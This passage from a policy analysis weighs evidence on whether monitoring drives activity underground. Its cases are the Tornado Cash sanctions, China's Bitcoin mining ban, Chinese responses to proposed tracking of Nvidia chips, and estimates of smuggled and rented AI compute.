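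The pool sizes are weak evidence against strong sorting. The 100 ETH pool would be the most convenient for someone laundering millions, so it should have held up best if large launderers had stayed while everyone else left. But lawful users with that much money have the most to lose by breaking sanctions, and their departure could have outweighed the launderers who stayed. Whoever remained had fewer new deposits to hide among, so losing ordinary users probably made the mixer less useful to criminals.

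The companies that run Ethereum cooperated less than the users did. "Builders" assemble transactions into blocks, and "proposers" choose which block to add to the ledger. Several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions for a year. On 17 August 2023 a US court ruled that the sanctions could apply to a program like Tornado Cash, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun excluding those transactions. After that, one company, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through large builders. The two largest proposers, which account for 40% of blocks, never changed their practices.

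Brownworth and colleagues avoid calling any of this compliance, because the sanctions mostly bind Americans and the ledger doesn't record nationality. They found that proposers earned 15% to 23% less in fees from blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, and concluded that proposers who accepted those blocks were acting on principle. It seems just as likely that these proposers were indifferent, since screening blocks takes some effort.

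One willing block builder was enough to keep Tornado Cash working, because a transaction takes up very little room in a block. That does not apply to AI chips, but the court ruling's effect on firms might. The firms that changed their behaviour did so when the law became clearer, which suggests that part of what had looked like defiance was uncertainty about whether the rule applied to them.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues followed the ledger until 19 June and found no clear rebound. Three months is a short time, and some users may still have been worried about the law. By contrast, the methamphetamine market recovered from its 1995 shortage within 18 months, without any loosening of the controls. Drug makers needed only a new supplier, but a mixer works less well when it has fewer users.

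### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the closest parallel to covert AI development, because it is computation on an industrial scale. Specialised machines make trillions of guesses a second until one finds a number that lets its owner add the next batch of payments to the ledger and collect new bitcoin. The total rate of guessing, called the hashrate, is hundreds of exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

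China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, citing financial stability and energy conservation. Its share of the world total was already falling, according to figures from Cambridge Judge Business School. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) covers the months after the ban. The main estimates for recent years come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining services company Luxor, and appear in Reuters (2025) and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

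| Date | China's estimated share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

Global mining recovered within about six months. Hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and was back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, on 21 December. The low point is an estimate for a single day and probably exaggerates the loss. Some of the machines went to Kazakhstan, and *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of them crossing the border. Between April and August, Kazakhstan's share of global hashrate rose from 8.2% to 18.1% and the American share from 16.8% to 35.4%, according to Rauchs of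 the Cambridge centre.

The zero in the table is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance took its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the income. The pools inferred each miner's location from an internet address, which a miner can disguise. Germany and Ireland together appeared to host 5% of the world's mining, though the Centre knew of no meaningful activity in either country.

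The centre doubted that so much mining could restart in a month, and its figures support that doubt. China's reported hashrate rose by 30.5 EH/s between August and September, but the world total rose by only about 16 EH/s. Unless other countries lost about 14 EH/s of capacity within weeks, much of that Chinese mining must already have been running in August under false locations. China's reported share was therefore least accurate in the two months when the ban seemed most effective.

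By June 2026 China was still the third-largest mining country, after the United States and Russia, with about 115 EH/s. That is well over half of the world's total in December 2021, although newer machines are much faster. Another data company, CryptoQuant, put China's share at 15% to 20% in late 2025.

These recent figures depend less on internet addresses. Hashrate Index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they run (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Sales by Canaan, a large maker of the machines, offer a separate check. Reuters reports that Canaan got 2.8% of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's later *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* is less useful here because it is a survey of 49 firms with 48% of global hashrate, and covert miners are unlikely to answer surveys.

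Enforcement continues, but its effects are hard to measure. During a crackdown in Xinjiang in December 2025, people on social media claimed that about 100 EH/s had gone offline. *Bitcoin Mining Network Rebounds After Scare in Xinjiang, China* cites a trade newsletter's finding that most pools recovered within days, suggesting a loss in the tens of EH/s. Philpot links enforcement in Xinjiang to an 8% fall in Chinese hashrate over the year to June 2026, but miners around the world were also shutting down older machines at the time because bitcoin prices were low.

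Covert mining may survive partly because officials tolerate it. Miners told Reuters that Xinjiang has electricity it can't send elsewhere, and an industry source said some cash-strapped local governments had built too many data centres. A local official with spare power to sell has little reason to look for miners. So the 12% to 20% still in China doesn't measure how much computing can escape a government determined to find it.

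The ban achieved much of its aim if that was to reduce mining within China, even by the higher estimates. Measured against the goal of reducing mining worldwide, its leakage reached nearly 100% within six months.

The ban also separated miners by visibility, but not in the way critics of monitoring would predict. Miners who moved to the United States joined an industry in which many large companies are listed on stock exchanges and publish their capacity, while those who stayed in China had to hide. Moving therefore probably made some mining more visible than before, and visibility fell most among the miners who stayed.

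### Whether displaced mining did more harm

Climate researchers tried to measure k in the earlier inequality. According to Fortune (2022), Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated that the carbon intensity of bitcoin mining rose by 17% between 2020 and August 2021. The Independent reports that the renewable share of mining's power fell from 41.6% to 25.1%. Chinese miners had used a lot of hydroelectric power, and many of the new locations burned dirtier coal. Since the 17% is an average over all miners, the increase among those who moved should have been larger.

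If that is right, it is a rare documented case of displacement making an activity more harmful. However, August 2021 is one of the two months in which the Cambridge data showed no mining in China, so an estimate based on that map would wrongly place the hidden Chinese miners in other countries. The Independent notes that other studies found that bitcoin's reliance on fossil fuels had fallen since the crackdown. According to *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024), an earlier forecast by Sang and colleagues was that global emissions from mining would fall by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing capacity, and rise by 4.4% if they went wherever was most profitable. The sign of k depended on where the miners went, which nobody knew in advance and the internet addresses did not reliably show afterwards.

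### Why mining is easier to hide than AI training

Each mining machine guesses on its own and needs to exchange very little data with the others. An owner can spread machines over many small sites, use whatever power is cheap and switch everything off at once if electricity runs short or inspectors arrive. Chips that train a large AI model together have to exchange results constantly, which is much easier in one building. Philpot quotes a Luxor executive who says that AI facilities can't yet power down instantly as miners can.

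At 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible figure for current machines, 115 EH/s requires roughly 2.3 to 3.5 gigawatts. That is more than 50 times what 30,000 H100s would draw, including their cooling. Evidently, a lot of computing can continue under a ban if it is spread thinly enough and local officials don't search hard for it. A single site drawing 40 megawatts would be easier to find than the same load spread over hundreds of sheds.

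However, hidden AI training would be harder to notice in one respect. Every successful guess by a bitcoin miner appears on the public ledger, so analysts can estimate the world's total hashrate without knowing where the machines are. In 2021, these estimates showed that mining was recovering and made the gap in the Cambridge map stand out. AI developers publish no comparable total. If a tenth of the world's AI chips disappeared from a register, the overseer would have to work out from production and sales records how many were still running.

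## Chinese buyers, fear of tracking and the move to domestic chips

China did not cite monitoring as a reason for banning Bitcoin mining, but its officials did cite it in 2025, when Beijing began steering companies away from American AI chips. They warned that the United States might track the chips and switch them off remotely. This episode bears more directly than any other in AI on the claim that monitoring repels buyers, although Beijing also had other reasons to want companies to stop using the chips.

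### From the H20 to the H200

The first chip in dispute was the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip designed to stay within American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. In between, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington lifted the block, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator cited American legislators' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions and said unnamed American experts had disclosed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down was mature. The regulator did not cite any examination of an H20. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access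 or control them", as Tang reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). The bill had not advanced since its introduction, so the regulator was reacting to a proposal.

In August, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. In September, the internet regulator went further and told Alibaba and others to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

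In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences for the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the conditions. The seller had to identify the chips' eventual users, disclose anyone who would use them remotely and restrict resale. Each chip also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which let Washington collect a 25% tariff.

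Few H200s reached China at first. In July a senior American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to a Reuters story carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

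AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. That figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the figure is too high. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits better with Reuters' finding that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

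### Security fear, industrial policy or bargaining

Officials would have discouraged these purchases if they feared American tracking, wanted to build up Chinese chipmakers, or wanted something to trade with Washington. The orders alone cannot show which motive mattered most, but some of the details offer clues.

Industrial policy is the best-supported explanation for the move to domestic chips, partly because it came first. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, trace it to a 2017 government plan that named hardware as one of China's weak points in AI. The state has since invested heavily in chipmaking and urged companies to buy Chinese. When the United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, many Chinese technology companies realised how suddenly they could lose a supplier, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量*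 (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. All of this happened years before the Chip Security Act was introduced.

Tang and Tran also judge that H200 sales, after the United States allowed them, did not appear to alter China's push for self-sufficiency. They cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. Such a quota would help Chinese chipmakers without making American chips any safer.

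The August guidance is the best evidence of real security fear, because worried officials would protect government and military work first, although state bodies are also the easiest customers to steer towards domestic suppliers. But Beijing later let some of its largest internet companies install thousands of H200s, despite the American checks on who used them. Officials would have been unlikely to allow that if they were convinced the chips had a hidden off switch. More likely, they saw some risk and accepted it to get a much better chip.

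Even if the fear was sincere, much of it was probably not about monitoring. A location check on a chip that Nvidia has lawfully sold to a company in China would mostly confirm that the chip is in China. A remote off switch is far more threatening, but it is a tool for restricting chip use, not monitoring it.

Bargaining is the hardest motive to test. Tang and Tran think Beijing may use import approvals as leverage in wider negotiations. If Beijing had been bargaining for better chips, the pressure would probably have eased once Washington offered the H200. It eased only slightly, but Beijing could have been holding out for newer chips or for concessions on something else.

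The proposed tracking bill probably gave Chinese officials a respectable public reason for a policy they already had, and it may have affected the policy's timing, but there is little sign that it changed the policy's direction. A good test would compare how China treated American AI chips covered by the bill with how it treated similar ones that were not, but the bill covers every AI chip under export control.

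### What Chinese companies wanted

Beijing had to tell companies to cancel their orders because the companies wanted the chips. Before that instruction in September, but after the backdoor allegations became public, several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the RTX Pro 6000D.

Chinese developers had long preferred Western chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. In 2024, Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. Scarcity explains part of that gap, but developers also complained that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented.

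Prices suggest that demand for American chips remained strong in late 2026. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement notice in October listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. By the end of that month, a quoted price for a server with eight of the chips was roughly triple the price a year earlier. One purchase and one quote are limited evidence, but buyers would be unlikely to pay such prices for chips they thought were spying on them.

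There is little support, then, for the premise that monitoring burdens the companies enough to make them move. Clipper's customers stayed away by choice, whereas here a government moved its companies, and it can impose losses they would never have chosen. Whether an alternative exists "at a price they will pay" therefore depends on how much lost computing power Beijing will tolerate.

### What Huawei can supply

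So far, Beijing has had to tolerate foreign chips despite fears of tracking, because Huawei supplies far less computing power than Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. On these figures, Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and Epoch AI's upper estimate is 6%.

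The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 rely on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

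The shortage has also made Huawei's chips expensive. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the quoted price of the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip, rose by 20% to 50% in two months. Combining these prices with Epoch AI's performance figures gives a rough cost of computing power:

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
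|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, outside China | $40,000 | 2.5 | $16,000 |
| Nvidia H200, Chinese university purchase | $65,000 | 1 | $65,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | Over $37,000 | 0.5 | Over $74,000 |

On these figures, a dollar spent on the 950DT buys about a fifth as much computing power as a dollar spent on the B300. The gap is smaller for tasks limited by memory speed, where the B300 offers about twice as much per dollar. Even at its inflated Chinese price, the H200 is a slightly better deal than the 950DT. Most of the penalty for buying the 950DT instead of the B300 is due to American restrictions, which keep the B300 out of China altogether, and not to monitoring.

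Huawei's data centres show the same weakness. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest for AI. They estimate that its working chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Horinger has 7% of the largest site's computing power, but if all its chips worked on one model at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, they would reach California's regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Huawei's less mature software would slow the run, and the site probably serves many customers, but a developer could still train a model there that meets the threshold.

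Moving to Chinese chips is easier for running a finished model than for training one. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after even Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. But on 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The company says the system already handles large-scale traffic from real users.

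According to DeepSeek's own figures, in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds when inputs averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The speed is less remarkable because the system had already processed and stored 97% of that input, but this is clearly a working service. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, and perhaps by 2027.

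### Whether a separate supply chain is more dangerous

The last of the four premises is that activity does more harm after it moves. A Chinese developer that switches from Nvidia to Huawei has less computing power, at least for now. But it is also no longer subject to American registers, location checks and licence conditions, and it helps a rival supplier improve.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rules would have let China buy just under a million H200s. Together with Huawei's 2026 output, those would give Chinese buyers about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 if they refuse the H200s. If harm is proportional to compute, k in the earlier inequality is positive only if each operation becomes more than twice as dangerous. This comparison overstates the loss of computing power because it leaves out the chips China already has, its other chipmakers, and smuggled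 or rented computing.

The loss of visibility is limited because American officials could not see much in China anyway. Tang and Tran call it structurally very difficult to verify how a Chinese buyer uses a chip, since the buyer can pass it on after import or hide behind a shell company. Some kinds of observation also work regardless of who made the chips. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity by counting cooling units in commercial satellite images, and they judged that buildings were in use from signs such as moving fans and water vapour. Their method is imprecise, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and, like a location check, it can't show what the chips are computing.

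The Chinese government can tell Alibaba which chip orders to cancel, so it presumably also knows a good deal about who has Huawei's chips. Any future agreement between Washington and Beijing to monitor large training runs would depend on China's willingness to share that knowledge.

Growing skill with domestic chips is the more serious concern. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers push Ascend chips to their limits, Huawei fixes the problems they find, and the improved chips attract more developers. DeepSeek's free release of its inference code could speed this up. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reports that the company wants to help other teams move to Chinese hardware.

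So k may be negative now and rise later. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up with Nvidia by 2030, but in its optimistic scenario Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at least half of Nvidia's total shipments in 2026. Nvidia would be far ahead by then, but its lead would reassure people worried about the balance of power more than those who think a fixed amount of computing power is enough to build a dangerous model.

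Monitoring could be only a small part of the cause of such an outcome. American export controls and Beijing's import policy both pushed developers toward Huawei's Ascend chips. If both policies would have existed without the Chip Security Act, tracking caused almost no extra harm, however dangerous Huawei's chips prove to be.

### Selling monitored chips to keep buyers dependent

Some people argue that the United States should sell China good chips, with checks attached, to keep this feedback loop from starting. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Developers who buy Nvidia's chips write their programs for CUDA, its software platform, and rewriting them for another chip is slow and expensive. As long as they stay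 with Nvidia, Huawei gets less money and less practice, and Washington keeps a supply it can threaten to cut off.

Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst at the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, made much the same point, telling the state-run newspaper Global Times that Nvidia's advantage will weaken once its customers can run their models reliably on other chips (Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026)).

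If the goal is to keep China dependent on American chips, the checks need to be light. Tang and Tran warn that each extra layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which American firms have influence over China's AI industry, because it raises security concerns and gives Beijing another reason to rely on its own chips. This is plausible, but Tang and Tran are making a judgement informed by discussions among experts and do not try to measure the effect.

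The case against selling H200s to China is that it would gain computing power immediately but might never become dependent on American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei are broadly consistent with that estimate. Tang and Tran doubt that the sales would create lasting dependence, since Beijing can cap imports or tie them to purchases of Chinese chips. They suspect that China would use the H200 as a stopgap while its own production grows.

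For China, the case against selling chips looks stronger. A seller gives up a lot of computing power and gets little information in return, since it can barely verify what happens to a chip after import. The argument that sales make buyers dependent applies only if buyers are free to become dependent, and Beijing has made sure that its companies are not. That argument would be stronger for a country with no chip industry to protect.

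Nvidia's halt in November may show how much Chinese companies still depended on its chips. Chen expects the H20s and H200s already in China to support the companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. He thinks the harder problem will come when they need bigger clusters to train their next flagship models, because thousands of chips will have to work together reliably for months. If the companies can do that on Ascend chips without long delays, they had little dependence on Nvidia left to preserve.

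## Smuggled chips and rented foreign computing

Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips under licence can buy chips smuggled into China in breach of American law, or rent chips in data centres abroad. Renting them abroad was generally legal until the rule of 19 November 2026.

### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), is that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

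Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips to China both where they leave the lawful supply chain and where they reach buyers. For the export end, it listed indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025, which allege that chips equal to about 282,000 H100s were diverted. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total: an indictment over $2.5 billion worth of servers made by Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents), and chips that Nvidia could not find in the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (111,000).

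Some of these chips may never have reached China, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations, so Epoch AI discounts them. It then raises its estimate to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that journalists and officials have found about a quarter of the total. That rate is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 smuggled chips. A quarter of that is about 130,000, so Epoch AI is in effect counting fewer than half of the alleged chips as known arrivals.

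The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI gives a plausible range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. At 10%, the total would be two and a half times as large as at 25%.

Epoch AI estimated sales at the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. A dealer's yearly sales could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. With an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, this method gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

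The rough agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use some of the same cases and their intervals are so wide that they would probably overlap even if one estimate were badly wrong. Earlier estimates are not independent checks either. The newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending a CNAS estimate for 2024, and the same CNAS work inspired Epoch AI's model of the dealers.

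### What trade records and investigations add

Customs records provide a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. But many servers contain no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as when goods pass through a third place on the way.

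C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found far less because it counted only chips named in documents. It traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low.

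These purchases are small, but C4ADS reports that most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported in November that universities on an American blacklist had also obtained the chips. If the 56 chips were H100s working together, they could perform 10^23 operations, more than AlphaFold 2 needed, in about seven weeks. This gives some support to the premise that the actors who leave the monitored supply chain matter, at least for specialised models.

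Press investigations in late 2026 focused on Megaspeed, and Grunewald (2026) summarises them in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the rest, but gave no number. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

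If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's list of alleged cases shrinks by about 40%. Epoch AI allowed for this by starting its range for Megaspeed at zero. Other reports would raise the total. The Information, citing two unnamed people, reported that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, though Epoch AI may have already counted some of them.

The Supermicro case is easier to assess from the outside. A Bangkok company reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. Grunewald points out that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. It's hard to believe they all stayed in the country.

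### A market that a ban created

A large covert market almost certainly exists, but the evidence doesn't show that monitoring created it, because the buyers were getting around a ban. No American company could lawfully sell them most of the chips they wanted, with or without a tracker.

There was also very little tracking to avoid. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some high-risk shipments. Until that report came out in August 2025, buyers would have had no reason to avoid trackers they didn't know about.

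The timing also suggests that the ban drove smuggling. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips entered China between April and July 2025, while the US was blocking sales of the H20. Grey-market demand seems to have fallen after the US lifted the block. Epoch AI could not tell whether demand recovered after China began to discourage H20 purchases.

Chatham House argues that the grey market is growing faster than regulators' capacity to contain it. Epoch AI's estimates show growth from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Much of that growth came from better chips, since the number of chips rose by only about two thirds. Nobody has measured enforcement capacity in a way that would allow a comparison with the market's growth.

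A rough calculation gives the ban's leakage, the share of the denied compute that smuggling replaced. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that China had lawfully bought or made about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI compute added since 2022 at about 10%, and the share would presumably have been higher without a ban. If it had been 20%, China would have had 4.4 million H100-equivalents, 3.2 million more than it obtained lawfully. Smuggling replaced 660,000 of those, which would make the leakage 21%. Epoch AI's interval for smuggling gives a range of 9% to 50%.

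That is close to the carbon models' average and well below the estimates for the American cold-medicine laws. The 20% share is only a guess. If the share were 15%, leakage would be 31%, and if it were 25%, leakage would be 15%.

### What buyers pay to get round the ban

Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Individual deals vary more. One dealer charged $103 million for chips that would normally have cost about $50 million, while the markup in another deal was only 28%.

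At those prices, a fixed budget buys half to two thirds as much computing power. By the earlier reasoning, k is positive only if buyers of smuggled chips become more than 1.5 to 2 times as dangerous per operation.

The markup on smuggled chips seems tolerable because the domestic alternative is so expensive. Nvidia's B300 normally sells for $40,000. At double that price, it would cost $32,000 per H100-equivalent, less than half the price of computing power from Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The comparison is rough because it combines markups from 2024 and 2025 with chip prices from 2026. Smuggling also carries legal risk for suppliers, but much less for buyers, since selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China.

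Chinese buyers pay an extra $20,000 to $40,000 for a smuggled B300 because their lawful alternative is a worse chip or none at all. A Malaysian company that can lawfully buy a B300 with location software has little reason to pay that much more for one without it, so the markup doesn't measure what buyers would pay to avoid a tracker.

The markup on smuggled chips is still a useful gauge of whether checks make smuggling riskier, because dealers should charge more when they face more risk. Higher demand can also raise the markup, so researchers would need to compare it with prices for the same chips in countries that face no ban.

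### Whether location checks would shrink the market

The best study of this question is a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

The team decided that a method for checking a chip's location must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks, which time a signal's round trip to the chip, met all four criteria. All the others failed the security criterion.

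The team compared the two remaining methods, pings and inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings under any combination of assumptions the team tried, which is a stronger result than pings doing better on average. But all the scenarios came from one model, so a mistake in its structure would affect every result. The team also thinks pings have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a follow-up.

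Detecting diverted chips does not necessarily deter people from diverting them. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he concedes that the amount of smuggling the extra expense would deter is "unknowable". That is a fair description before anyone has introduced the checks, but it may be too pessimistic about the long run, since economists did estimate how drug precursor laws affected prices and supply once the laws were in force.

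Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first, and that location checks would at least sort them into likely and unlikely cases. Suppose a million exported chips carry the check and 30,000 of them are in China. If none of those 30,000 confirms its approved location, and 5% of the other chips also fail to respond, BIS has 78,500 chips to investigate, and 38% of them are in China, compared with 3% of chips picked at random.

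Such checks might have helped with Megaspeed. A year after Nvidia's audit, outsiders still can't tell whether 50,000 chips are in Southeast Asia or China. Regular pings from the day of installation would probably have shown which chips were missing within days of their disappearance.

Smugglers who face better detection might give up, raise their prices or move to countries that check less. Malaysia tightened its controls in 2025 when, under American pressure, it began to require permits for shipping AI chips of US origin, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In October 2026 its customs officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport. Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) adds that this was the fifth seizure that year linked to one suspected network, and that the five together were worth more than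 100 million ringgit, or about $24 million.

That is about 1.5% of the average yearly gap in the trade figures for 2024 and 2025. Officials have not named the chips' maker or destination, so it isn't certain that the servers were going to China. As with Australia's methamphetamine laboratories, more seizures could mean more smuggling or better enforcement. C4ADS also found shipments through Vietnam and India, but its figures combine 2023 to 2025, so they don't show whether smugglers moved there after Malaysia changed its rules.

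### Renting chips abroad

Location checks have little effect on renting, because the chip stays where its owner says it is. Hoefer's point about chips in Singapore also applies in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. A location check would correctly place a chip in California without showing who controls it.

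Until November, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for instance, rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. Renting was therefore a lawful form of displacement, since Chinese developers moved their work abroad to use chips that the export ban kept out of China.

For overseers, renting was better than smuggling. A cloud company outside China has billing records that a court may be able to obtain, and it needs Washington's permission or goodwill to keep buying American chips. Smuggled chips in a Chinese data centre give American officials neither advantage. Companies such as Alibaba were willing to rent, which also suggests that ordinary commercial records did not deter them. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to monitoring, however, because American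 officials seldom looked at those records.

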